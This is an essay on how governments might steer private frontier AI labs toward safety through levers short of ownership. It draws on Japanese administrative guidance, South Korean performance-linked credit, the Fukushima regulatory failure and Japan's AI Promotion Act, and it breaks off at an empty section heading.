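# Can States Steer Private AI Labs Toward Safety Without Owning Them?

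## What it takes to steer a firm the state does not own

Governments often want private companies to do things the companies would not otherwise do. A government can pass a law or buy the company outright, but it also has options in between, such as contracts, loans, licenses, export permits, official information and protection from lawsuits. A lever is anything of this kind that a state can give, withhold or impose to change what a firm does.

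The firms in question are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI division of SpaceX. China also has frontier labs. Governments that worry about these companies are concerned with their internal safety measures and with the testing and release of their models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks that illustrate the first two. Inside the lab, developers can study how to keep models under control, harden them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitor usage for illicit requests. For testing, they can give the government access to models before deployment so that officials can look for national security risks. The third, release, is the decision whether, when and to whom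 to make a model available. Ball notes that only the developer can take primary responsibility for the tasks on the list. Steering matters because officials cannot do a lab's safety research themselves, so the state has to get the lab to do it.

### Who pays for the labs

The American labs' funding is overwhelmingly private. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, and OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in a private round. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, names Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC among the investors in a separate placement of Anthropic shares. Several of these companies sell chips or computing to AI developers, so part of the money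 is likely to return to them. Anthropic disclosed nearly $900 billion in computing commitments in its filing.

Whether the labs make money depends on the accounting. Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more than they have made. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to revaluing notes as the share price rose. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. A public grant of a few hundred million dollars would not change the plans of a firm with that much money.

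Large shareholders do not necessarily steer the firm either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon was to hold 14.7% of Anthropic's capital after the offering and Google 13.7%, but that their shares generally carry no votes and a company belonging to the founders was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Anyone who proposes a state shareholding therefore has to say what rights would come with it.

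The labs mostly need things other than cash from governments. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists chips, electric power, permits, government purchasing and access to foreign markets.

### Between a free hand and full ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected the US government to adopt one policy measure after another to control AI as its national security concerns grew, and to get most of what it wanted without buying any firms. They called this process "soft nationalization" and argued that the government would not nationalize AI in the ordinary sense, which means taking over full ownership and control of a private firm.

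The essay sorts the possible levers into thirteen sets, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, begins with reports on key metrics and ends with government liaisons stationed permanently in the lab, modeled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Limits on development begin with a duty to report large training runs, then move to advance approval, licensing, and, at the extreme, a ban. Shareholding ranges from a minority stake of 10–25% to a complete buyout.

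Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons why a buyout would probably stay a last resort. Policymakers would fear losing the innovation that private competition brings. Labs inside companies such as Google are hard to separate from the rest of the business. The legal and political fight would be enormous, and milder measures would probably satisfy the government. The price has also risen since they wrote, with one lab now valued at $1.5 trillion. But a government frightened enough by a new model might accept these drawbacks, so the argument is stronger as a forecast for ordinary times than for a crisis.

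As a reader pointed out when *Soft Nationalization* appeared, most industries are heavily regulated and governments buy from thousands of firms, yet no one calls those firms nationalized. The essay's defenders conceded that the label "soft nationalization" fits the mildest measures poorly. It is more useful to ask who makes the decision under each measure. The Cairo Review does roughly this with a four-step scale. The first step is visibility, which includes reports, evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, where the government has a say over some training runs or releases. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified projects and depend on defense work, and the last is seizure. On this account, the United States is building up its supervision under pressure, while China has less need to seize firms because it started with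 many ways to direct them.

### Why Japan, South Korea, China and the Pentagon

Governments steered private firms long before AI labs existed, and the best-studied examples are in East Asia. A developmental state makes industrial growth its main task and uses a capable bureaucracy to direct private firms toward it. Haggard's *Developmental States* traces the concept to Chalmers Johnson's 1982 book on Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Johnson distinguished Japan from both state socialism and the "regulatory state" of the English-speaking countries. The classic period was the 1950s and 1960s in Japan, and the 1960s and 1970s in South Korea and Taiwan.

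The sociologist Peter Evans compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s, and argued that states that steered private firms effectively had bureaucracies close enough to firms to know them and independent enough not to serve them. He called this combination embedded autonomy, in a book of the same name (Evans 1995). Recruitment on merit and long careers make officials loyal to their own organization, and dense ties to business give them information and a way to keep renegotiating goals. Without those ties, officials do not know what firms can do and cannot rely on them to carry out a policy, and without independence, they cannot rise above the interests of the companies they deal with. The same difficulty arises with AI, since many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to supervise a lab have worked at one.

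The comparison includes Japan and South Korea because they are the core cases of this literature and used different methods. Japanese officials made informal requests while holding other powers in reserve, and South Korean officials tied support to measured performance. China adds control over permission to operate, and it is the only one of the three that now has to apply its methods to its own frontier labs. US defense purchasing is included because it shows the American state, usually classed as a regulatory state, dealing with technology firms as a very large customer. The US case also has something similar to embedded autonomy. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes how program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, stay in constant contact with researchers, connect people who do not know one another, and set competing technologies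 against each other.

The success of industrial policy in Japan and South Korea is weak evidence that similar methods would make AI labs safer, for two reasons. First, these countries are famous because they succeeded. Haggard points out that governments all over the developing world tried industrial policy, often with poor results, so the use of a method in Tokyo or Seoul does not show that it works. Second, the goal was different. A company that a ministry pushes into exporting may end up richer for it, and exports are easy to count. A lab pushed into three more months of testing bears a cost its customers may never notice, and nobody can measure safety as well as exports.

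### When a firm complies

A lever works only if the firm needs something the state holds and the state attaches a condition to it. The state must also be able to check whether the firm meets the condition, and be willing to follow through if it does not. A subsidy without conditions, for example, gives the firm money without requiring anything in return. A firm also has little reason to comply if nobody can check the condition or if it does not believe the state's threat.

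The last two requirements, together with the size of the stakes, fit into a simple comparison. Let d be the chance that the state detects a breach, p the chance that it then acts, L what the firm loses if it does act, and C what it costs the firm to comply. A firm that complies pays C for certain. A firm that does not comply loses L only if the state both notices and acts, so its expected loss is d × p × L. A firm that looks only at expected cost will comply when

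d × p × L > C

L can be a fine or a benefit the firm stops receiving. Ball makes the same point about governance in general, which often works both by holding people accountable and by offering legal protection or easier market access in return for good conduct. The inequality helps find the weak point in a lever, but it is not a forecast, because it leaves out a great deal, including reputation, the convictions of a lab's own staff and the chance that the state punishes a firm that did comply.

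To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a government asks a lab to test every new model for two months before the lab's own employees may use it, and the delay costs the lab $0.4 billion. If the lab breaks the rule, the government can withdraw permits and contracts worth $10 billion.

| Invented case | d | p | L | d × p × L | C | Does the lab comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in the lab | 0.50 | 0.50 | $10bn | $2.5bn | $0.4bn | Yes |
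| No inspectors | 0.02 | 0.50 | $10bn | $0.1bn | $0.4bn | No |
| No inspectors, penalty doubled | 0.02 | 0.50 | $20bn | $0.2bn | $0.4bn | No |
| Inspectors, but a penalty the state is afraid to use | 0.50 | 0.02 | $20bn | $0.2bn | $0.4bn | No |

Without inspectors, a penalty 25 times the cost of complying is still too small to make the lab comply. The government would have to either raise the penalty above $40 billion or raise the chance of detection from 2% to a little over 8%. The last row shows that a very large penalty may also hurt the state, for instance when its own agencies depend on the lab's models, and then p falls as L rises.

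The chance of detection also differs a good deal between the three kinds of conduct. Everybody can see a public release. The state can observe the tests it runs itself, but only on the version it receives, and Ball notes that developers were already updating model weights almost weekly in 2025. Safety work inside the lab, and models that only employees use, are close to invisible from outside. Governments are therefore likely to have the most success with release and the least with internal measures, even where the penalty is the same.

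C also depends on whether other labs face the same demand. A lab that delays alone may lose customers to its rivals, but each lab loses less if all of them must delay. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if other labs did not, but would take other steps to pace frontier development only if the whole industry did. So a firm can refuse a demand that it would accept if every lab had to meet it.

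A state's leverage over a firm can also shrink because its policy succeeds. In the countries Evans studied, government protection helped local computer firms grow until they were attractive partners for multinationals such as IBM. Once the local firms had their partners' technology and markets, they needed the state less, and its leverage fell. The frontier labs have grown mostly on private money, so they start out more independent than those firms did.

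The inequality describes when a firm will obey the state, whatever the state asks for, including releasing a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. Steering labs toward safety therefore also requires the state to want safety. Evans warns that a phrase like "the state wants" is shorthand for a project that some group of officials has and that others in the same government may oppose. Opposing projects are easy to find in AI. Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to put technological superiority over China first and to avoid slowing its labs without an international agreement. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic over limits the company had placed on military use of its models. If officials have other priorities, their having strong influence over labs can be worse for safety than their having none.

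### Telling influence from coincidence

Labs take many precautions that governments want, and governments readily claim credit for them. To say that a policy tool changed a lab's behavior, one should be able to show that the lab gave up something of value, that it had planned otherwise, that the change came after the pressure, and that firms not under the same pressure did not do the same.

Each part removes a rival explanation. A lab gives up little by promising to continue its existing practice, so such a promise is not evidence of influence. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows why a lab's own plans matter. The company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and, as The Cairo Review recounts, gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The decision was costly and cautious, but on that account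 the company made it, so the episode does not count as a success for any government lever. Timing rules out changes that were under way before officials asked for them. The comparison with other firms is needed because labs copy one another and respond to the same customers, accidents and research.

The test is strict and will miss some real influence. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so there may be no unpressured firm to compare with. Labs' plans are usually secret unless a leak, a lawsuit or an announced release date reveals them. A lab may also give way before anyone makes a demand because its lawyers expect one, so no visible pressure precedes the change. When a case fails the test, it is usually fair to conclude only that influence has not been shown, not that there was none.

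## Informal guidance backed by other powers: Japan

Administrative guidance is a request by an official body that is not legally binding but is often backed by the body's other powers. For example, a ministry with no legal power to set steel output might ask steelmakers to produce less, and they comply because the ministry also decides how much coal they may import. Officials in many countries use such requests because they take less work and time than formal orders. Japan is the classic case because its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran industrial policy from 1949 to 2001, relied on them during the country's fastest growth.

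Scholars disagree sharply about how well the requests worked, and they interpret some of the same events in opposite ways. *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982) credits the ministry with a large part in Japan's industrial rise. *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (Miwa and Ramseyer, 2002) concludes that MITI had few ways to compel firms and that firms often ignored it.

### What MITI held

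Japan had few natural resources and was short of the foreign currency to pay for imports. Until 1964 the government therefore kept a foreign exchange budget, and MITI decided how much currency went to which imports. A company needed an allocation to buy foreign machinery or raw materials. Johnson calls these allocations the ministry's decisive tool. MITI also controlled imports of some goods directly. Imports of coking coal, which steelmakers use, stayed under control after most other import controls had ended, because the ruling party depended on votes from mining villages.

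The government also had a say over foreign technology, and car companies needed its approval to build under a European license. *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther, 1990) recounts that Mitsubishi failed to win support for a deal with Fiat, as did Kawasaki for a deal with Benz. One European carmaker planned to let its Japanese partner keep building its model for free, because an unpaid arrangement would not need approval.

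The government could also offer companies favors, among which Johnson lists cheap loans from state banks, subsidies, tax breaks and exemption from import duties on equipment. He thought official support mattered more in Japan than elsewhere because companies relied on borrowed money. In 1972 their own capital covered only about 16% of their financing, against 52% in the United States. Miwa and Ramseyer reply that private banks lent at market rates and did not need a signal from MITI. They point to Sanko Steamship, which avoided the controls attached to government loans by giving up those loans in the mid-1950s and raising money privately. It grew faster than any other Japanese shipping company, and its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973.

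MITI dealt with industry partly through advisory councils of company presidents, bankers and scholars. Officials learned from the councils what firms could do, and firms helped write the policy they would later have to follow. Retired officials were another link. Senior bureaucrats usually left between 50 and 55, and many moved into powerful posts in companies, banks and public corporations. A company with a former official on its board could learn early what the ministry wanted. But a serving official who hoped for such a post had a reason not to anger the companies, so the link could also give companies influence over the ministry.

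### How a request became hard to refuse

MITI, or an industry that wanted its help, identified a problem such as falling prices or too many producers. A council or trade association worked out a plan, and a MITI bureau then asked each firm to do its part. A firm could lawfully decline, but it would soon need the ministry's approval for something else. In Johnson's account, firms that responded to official signals got easier access to capital, tax breaks and permission to import technology. Officials seldom had to threaten anyone openly, because firms could work out what might happen if they refused.

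The legal scholar John Haley described the same practice as a sign of weakness. *Authority without power* (Haley, 1995) argued that weak legal controls throughout Japanese history had encouraged strong informal ones, based on custom and consensus. According to *Authority with Power*, a review of the book, Haley held that a rule works only if people agree with it or somebody enforces it, so whoever controls enforcement decides whether the rule has any effect. MITI had the standing to say what an industry ought to do, but in most industries it had no legal power to punish firms that disagreed, so it had to persuade them, bargain with them or find pressure elsewhere.

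MITI also had difficulty checking what happened to imports once they were in the country. In cotton spinning, it allocated currency for raw cotton according to the number of spindles each firm had registered. Spinning on unregistered spindles was illegal, but the ministry never enforced the ban. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, hundreds of small firms bought cotton from other importers and spun it anyway, and by 1961 they made nearly 15% of the industry's output.

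### Sumitomo Metals and the coking coal

The best-known test of MITI's power came in 1965, during a slump in demand for steel. On July 12 the presidents of the six largest steelmakers agreed to limit output for the next quarter to 90% of its level in the six months to March. A private agreement like this was not binding and could bring criminal charges under competition law, so the firms asked MITI to endorse it.

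Sumitomo Metals, one of the six, went along reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than its rivals, and it wanted the limits to apply only to steel sold in Japan. In November, after months of fruitless talks, it said it would stop cooperating. MITI told it to cut production. On November 19 the ministry's top official, Shigeru Sahashi, announced MITI would limit the company's imports of coking coal. Sumitomo replied it would sue if the ministry tried to punish it.

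Miwa and Ramseyer checked how much harm the threat could do. Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in stock and planned to produce about 10% more than its quota. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, the company would have to draw a tenth of a month's supply from its stock each month:

2 months' stock ÷ 0.1 month's supply used per month = 20 months

To empty Sumitomo's coal stock in six months, MITI would have had to allocate the company a third less coal than it used each month. Sumitomo said that even then it could import pig iron, which needed no permit. In the end, MITI allocated all the coal that the quota required.

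The settlement in January 1966 mostly favored Sumitomo. The company had exceeded its quota for October to December by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry did not count the exports and deducted only the remaining 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. In August the company announced that it would not observe the limits if they continued into October, and MITI ended them within days.

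Most scholars have nevertheless described the dispute as a victory for MITI. Johnson wrote that the ministry held firm and won, although he noted that Sumitomo's export quota also rose. In another well-known version, Sumitomo's president had to visit the heads of the other steelmakers in December and promise to cooperate. Haley, by contrast, thought that Sumitomo had forced MITI to retract its threat and won a larger share of production. The tonnages fit Haley's reading better. Sumitomo did accept a limit on domestic sales, but it had supported one in principle from the start, so the limit is poor evidence that MITI changed Sumitomo's plans.

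MITI was largely acting on a request from Sumitomo's competitors when it told the company to produce less. The other five steelmakers wanted this cut and had taken their agreement to the ministry partly to get it. Officials who depend on an industry for their information and plans can easily end up enforcing what some of its firms want.

### Honda and the bill that failed

MITI had already tried to get formal powers. Japan was preparing to open its markets, and the ministry thought the country's car industry had too many small producers to survive against General Motors and Ford. In 1961 it proposed to sort carmakers into three groups, for ordinary passenger cars, specialty cars such as sports models, and minicars. A company would be allowed to produce only within its group, and new production would need MITI's permission.

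The industry's advisory panel, which included the presidents of the major car companies, endorsed the general idea in December 1962. When MITI turned to specific measures early in 1963, the presidents balked, because none of them wanted their own company to be the one that disappeared. Genther quotes one panel member who admitted that it was hard to reconcile what members agreed on the panel with what they had to do as heads of their own companies. Panels like this one helped MITI get agreement on principles, but the agreement did not bind anyone when a measure would hurt a particular firm.

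In March 1963 the cabinet sent the Diet, Japan's parliament, a broader bill covering several industries it considered vulnerable to foreign competition. The bill would have relaxed competition law and given MITI authority to promote mergers and specialization. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opposed it. The banks also opposed it because they feared interference with the company groups they financed, as did Keidanren, the main business federation, which did not want MITI to have more power. The bill failed to pass in three sessions, and MITI dropped it in 1964.

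Honda, then a motorcycle maker, had the most to lose, because the plan would have shut it out of car production before it began. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, quarreled with Sahashi and later recalled his position as "The government couldn't tell me what to do." The company was able to resist because it was the country's largest motorcycle producer and one of its largest exporters. It also hurried to start making cars before the law could pass. According to Honda's *Launching the S360 and T360*, management ordered its engineers in January 1962 to speed up development, and they had prototypes in about four and a half months. Honda began selling a small truck in August 1963 and a sports car in October.

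Genther adds that Honda put the car on sale before fully testing it, then had to withdraw and redesign it because of technical problems. MITI wanted fewer producers, but its plan brought one into the market early with an unfinished product. Any government that plans to close an industry to newcomers gives them the same reason to hurry. For example, a rule that exempted AI models already on the market would reward a lab for releasing a model before finishing its tests.

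### Guidance after the controls went

MITI's control over imports was already shrinking before the Sumitomo dispute. By volume, 44% of imports were free of restrictions in 1960 and 92% in 1963. The foreign exchange budget ended in 1964, and restrictions on passenger car imports ended in 1965. Carmakers still had a reason to work with the ministry because controls on foreign investment remained, and they wanted to keep American companies out for as long as possible.

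In the late 1960s MITI used guidance and loans to encourage mergers among carmakers. Its main success was the merger of Nissan and Prince in 1966. Prince was in financial trouble and its bank was already looking for a partner, so MITI found one and arranged a state loan of 8 billion yen. MITI also supported an attempt to combine Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries, but it collapsed. Fuji and Isuzu feared that Mitsubishi would absorb them, and the available loans were too small to change their minds. Guidance helped firms do what they already had reason to do but had little effect on those that saw the request as a threat to their independence.

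The courts also made it riskier for officials to use one power to enforce a demand about something else. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI had illegally refused an export license for equipment bound for trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. The ministry wanted to honor an agreement among American allies to keep sensitive technology from communist countries, but the court held that the trade statute allowed refusals only for direct economic reasons. In another case, a court convicted the mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, for refusing water to a developer who would not contribute to local schools, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989.

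For companies, the oil cartel case mattered more. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* describes how, after the American occupation ended in 1952, the government came to permit or tolerate many cartels, partly through administrative guidance. When Arab producers cut oil supplies in the early 1970s, Japanese refiners limited output and fixed prices while working closely with MITI. Prosecutors charged them anyway, and the trial court convicted them in 1980. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions, clearing two companies and one executive.

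The defense that MITI had approved the prices failed. The trial court reasoned that the refiners could have ignored official advice because it was not binding, and that the initiative had come from them. The Supreme Court allowed some guidance on prices where circumstances required it, the method was reasonable and the effect did not defeat the purpose of competition law. But companies could no longer assume that a ministry's approval would protect them. They had previously weighed mainly the consequences of refusing a request, and now also had to consider whether they could be tried for complying.

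The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, in force from October 1994, set general legal limits on guidance. Officials must stay within their agency's duties and may rely only on voluntary cooperation. They may not penalize a firm for declining, and an agency with licensing powers may not hint that it will use them to force compliance. A firm can ask officials to put most requests in writing and name the official responsible. These rules address almost every step in the method MITI had used.

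Even so, *System Change?* (2002), an article in a journal of Japanese law, assumes from the start that the Act had failed to constrain the bureaucracy. One likely reason is that the firm itself has to object. A company that expects to need a ministry's help next year may decide that requesting written instructions is not worth the ill will, whatever its legal rights.

### Did the favored industries grow faster?

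Case studies cannot settle whether Japan's policies raised growth, since each side can choose its own cases. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein 1993; journal version 1996) compares whole sectors instead. It measures how much better or worse than average the government treated each sector through cheap state loans, taxes, subsidies and trade protection, then tests whether the favored sectors later grew faster or became more productive.

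They found that a disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing sectors, the opposite of what admirers of MITI expected, and they found no evidence that it raised productivity. The support did move labor and capital toward the favored sectors, but the money tended to follow political influence rather than the sectors' prospects.

Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the exercise for the 1990s, when the economy was stagnant. The model estimated, for each sector and year:

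productivity growth = a + b₁ × loans + b₂ × tax relief + b₃ × subsidies

Each measure of support is the sector's difference from the national average in the previous year. If support had helped, the b coefficients would be clearly positive. In 180 observations, the estimates were −0.005 for loans, 0.198 for tax relief and 0.038 for subsidies, and none differed significantly from zero. Electricity, gas and water relied on state loans far more than any other sector, and their productivity fell by about 2% a year. Electrical machinery used slightly fewer such loans than average, and its productivity rose by about 8% a year. The estimate for tax relief became significant when Pinkovskiy left out mining, although he thought this was probably because the tax data lumped several machinery industries together.

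Defenders of the policy reply that governments often help industries because they are in trouble, so slow growth among the recipients does not prove that the help was useless. Johnson preferred to compare how an industry developed with how it would have developed without support. He also stressed that machinery rose from 14% of Japan's exports in the early 1950s to 39% in the early 1960s, while textiles fell from about 30% to 8%. Okazaki (2017) argues that industrial policy helped Japan's development because other parties restrained MITI and corrected its attempts to intervene too much. The Honda episode fits this view well, since MITI was trying to nurture an industry but misjudged which firms that industry needed.

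Beason and Weinstein provide strong evidence against the claim that Japan systematically picked winners. Their evidence on guidance itself is weaker, because loans and tax breaks can be measured more easily than conversations between officials and company presidents. Sector averages also don't show whether a particular firm changed its plans.

### Pollution agreements

MITI mostly used its requests to promote growth. Johnson observed that Japan kept pursuing rapid industrial growth long after serious environmental damage was widely known, because a bureaucracy built around one national goal responds slowly to harms outside it. He thought that after the goal changed in the 1970s, Japan dealt with pollution more effectively than the United States did.

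Local governments moved first. In 1964 a power company wanted to build a coal-fired station on reclaimed land in Yokohama. The city had little legal authority over smoke from power plants, but the land could not be transferred without its consent. It used this power to get the company to agree to control dust, burn low-sulfur coal and let city officials inspect the plant. Other cities and prefectures copied the method. By the 1990s, local governments had made tens of thousands of these agreements, many stricter than national law.

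This was close to MITI's method, since the city used its power over land to get a concession on smoke. It worked better for several reasons. The company needed a particular site, so it could not hold out as Sumitomo could with two months of coal in its yard. It also signed specific terms, and inspectors could measure sulfur and dust. Residents near the plants knew when the air was bad, and they elected the mayors who negotiated with the companies. They could also sue, and in 1972 a court held six companies in the industrial city of Yokkaichi jointly liable for illness caused by their emissions.

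Sulfur dioxide levels in Japanese cities fell steeply during the 1970s. The agreements cannot account for all of the decline, because the Diet passed or strengthened 14 pollution laws in late 1970 and the government later charged polluters for the health costs of their emissions. But Yokohama, whose voters would breathe the smoke, made its agreement before those laws and required equipment and fuel that national law did not. The agreement is therefore better evidence of government influence over safety than anything in MITI's dealings with steel or car companies.

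### One ministry for promotion and safety

Nuclear power had almost none of these advantages. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), promoted nuclear energy, and from 2001 it also contained the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which supervised the plants. The state's formal powers were far greater than Yokohama's had been, because a utility could not run a reactor without a license. In practice, regulators left important precautions to the utilities' judgment.

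On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. Its July 2012 report called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

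The commission based this verdict on specific decisions. It found that by 2006 both the regulators and TEPCO knew that a tsunami that reached the plant's ground level could knock out all electricity. The agency did not order TEPCO to protect the plant, and TEPCO did not do so on its own. Regulators had also treated measures against severe accidents as voluntary. In the early 1990s, a government safety body considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why plants did not need to. The agency also knew of the measures against power loss that the United States introduced after the September 2001 attacks, but did not require them in Japan.

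The commission called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to supervise. The utilities knew much more about their plants than the officials did, and they worried that new safety rules would force reactor shutdowns or weaken their position in lawsuits. The regulators also had a reason to avoid strict rules, since demanding major changes would have meant admitting that plants they had already approved were unsafe. Retired officials took jobs in the power industry, which brought the two sides even closer. The agency had the close ties to industry that Evans describes in embedded autonomy, but it lacked the independence that the concept also requires.

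A stronger penalty would not have solved the problem, because METI could already stop a reactor, which would have cost TEPCO far more than a seawall or better-protected generators. METI lacked the will to use this power because a long shutdown would also have damaged its own energy policy. In September 2012 the government moved supervision to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Environment Ministry and outside METI's control. The commission had warned that reorganization would not be enough unless the regulators' attitudes also changed.

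### The AI Promotion Act

Japan returned to guidance for AI. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law set up a headquarters chaired by the prime minister to prepare a national AI plan. It requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no fines for those that do not. Officials may study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and may use what they learn to give companies guidance, advice and information. The Act does not let them order a lab to test a model or delay its release.

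A company can still face consequences under other laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. But the Japanese government has no power over the leading labs comparable to MITI's control of foreign currency. These labs are mostly American, raise their money outside Japan and can train their models without Japanese permission. They do want Japanese customers and a good reputation with Japanese ministries, which gives officials some influence over products sold in the country but much less over models that labs use only internally. As the Act's name suggests, its main purpose is to increase the development and use of AI, so the headquarters that is supposed to address the risks also has to promote the technology.

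Two early episodes show how hard it is to tell whether a company acted because officials asked it to. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, and users quickly made clips with characters from Japanese animation. In early October, after complaints in several countries, OpenAI announced that it would give rights holders more control over their characters. About a week later, the minister in charge made public that the Japanese government had asked the company not to infringe Japanese copyrights.

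In January 2026 the Japanese government asked X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualized images of real people without their consent. The minister in charge said legal measures were possible if the company did not act. X had announced new restrictions by then, but Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked the chatbot, and British regulators had opened an investigation. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but the restrictions cannot be credited to it. Both requests also concerned visible harm from a product already on the market.

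## Support tied to measured performance: South Korea

Japanese ministries could rarely show whether a company had done what they asked. In the 1960s and 1970s, South Korea's government set firms numerical targets, usually for the value of their exports, and made cheap credit depend on meeting them. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden called this arrangement reciprocity, in which the state ties a firm's support to measured performance and withdraws it if the firm falls short. India and Turkey also subsidized their industries, but in Amsden's account they mostly did so without requiring performance in return.

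Discipline in this sense meant punishing poor performers and rewarding only good ones. Amsden thought the rewards mattered more, because the government kept favoring the same few business groups. A group that exported well or took on a risky new industry got licenses to expand into more profitable industries.

### Credit in exchange for exports

General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961. Within weeks his government arrested leading businessmen for illicit profits, then released most of them on condition that they build factories in basic industries. Five months after the coup it nationalized the banks. It also guaranteed foreign loans, so a company that wanted long-term capital had to go through officials. The alternative was the "curb" market of informal moneylenders.

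Amsden's figures show how much official favor was worth (annual averages, in percent):

| Source of credit | 1966–70 | 1971–75 | 1976–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal lenders | 54.2 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary bank loan | 24.4 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Foreign loan | 6.4 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| Foreign loan, real cost | −3.1 | −3.0 | −2.7 |

The last row is the foreign interest rate plus the yearly fall in the won, minus Korean inflation. For 1966–70 this is 6.4 + 5.1 − 14.6 = −3.1. A company allowed to borrow abroad therefore paid back less, in real terms, than it had received.

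Banks also gave short-term credit automatically to any exporter with a letter of credit, a foreign bank's promise to pay for the goods. According to K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development, the interest rate on this credit was up to 17 percentage points lower than on general loans between 1966 and 1972.

Officials set each year's national target by adding up the export forecasts of individual firms. From 1965 they reviewed the results with company heads at monthly meetings chaired by Park. According to *Modularization of Korea's development experience* (2014), he missed only five of these meetings before his death in 1979. The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity* describes ministers and businessmen sitting in silence after Park asked why one target had not been met. South Korea's exports passed $10 billion in December 1977, three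 years ahead of schedule.

If a firm disappointed the government, its bank could ignore its next loan application or decline to renew its existing loans, and tax inspectors might investigate it. Shinjin, a carmaker, sold more cars than Hyundai in the 1960s but could not keep up with it in the 1970s. When Shinjin went bankrupt, the government transferred its holdings to the Daewoo group.

The targets probably changed how firms behaved. Amsden reports a survey in which 105 exporters described the effect of their targets. In 37% of the answers for 1976, exporters said the targets had helped production grow faster, and in 10% they said the targets had made no difference. In the other 53% they named some harm, such as lower profits or goods diverted from the home market. Companies that sell at a loss to meet a target have given something up, so their answers are better evidence of influence than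 the export totals. The government offset some of the losses by keeping out imports, which let the same companies charge more at home.

It is less clear how much this system contributed to the export boom. K-Developedia notes that exports were already growing by about 43% a year before the monthly meetings began, after two devaluations of the won, and that subsidies per exporter were about the same in the 1950s as in the 1960s. It quotes the economists Leroy Jones and Il SaKong, who thought exports grew mainly because currency reform had closed off easier ways to get rich. Before the reform, a businessman with privileged access to cheap dollars had little reason to look for customers abroad. Amsden argues instead that manufactured exports hardly moved after the devaluation of early 1961 and took off in 1963, when the official exchange rate did not change and export subsidies rose sharply.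 On either account, the targets may have sustained the boom without starting it.

### The end of the Kukje group

The best-known company to lose its credit was Kukje, one of the country's largest chaebol, or family-controlled business groups. In February 1985 its main bank and the finance ministry announced that they would break it up, and other groups took over its businesses.

Officials said that Kukje had borrowed too much and managed its companies badly. Amsden includes Kukje among her examples of the government's hard line on such firms. Many Koreans believed that its chairman had offended President Chun Doo-hwan by giving too little to foundations close to him. The timing added to the suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Kukje Collapse Hurts South Korea Port* recounts that the announcement came just after an election in which a new opposition party had beaten Chun's party by a wide margin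 in Pusan. Moneylenders stopped accepting Kukje's promissory notes, and many of the city's shoemakers ran out of cash for daily operations.

In 1993, after the return to democracy, the Constitutional Court held that the finance ministry had violated the constitution by ordering the break-up. Another court made the bank return 1.3 million shares in a finance company because their owner had handed them over under duress. Prosecutors declined to charge Chun.

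Kukje's debts were real, so the official reason had some basis. But Amsden concedes that most of the government's friends had needed a rescue at least once, and that no company could survive a political challenge to the government. If many groups ran into trouble and only some lost their credit, poor performance alone cannot explain which ones did. Other chairmen could reasonably conclude that donations protected a company at least as well as exports did.

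### What the heavy industry drive achieved

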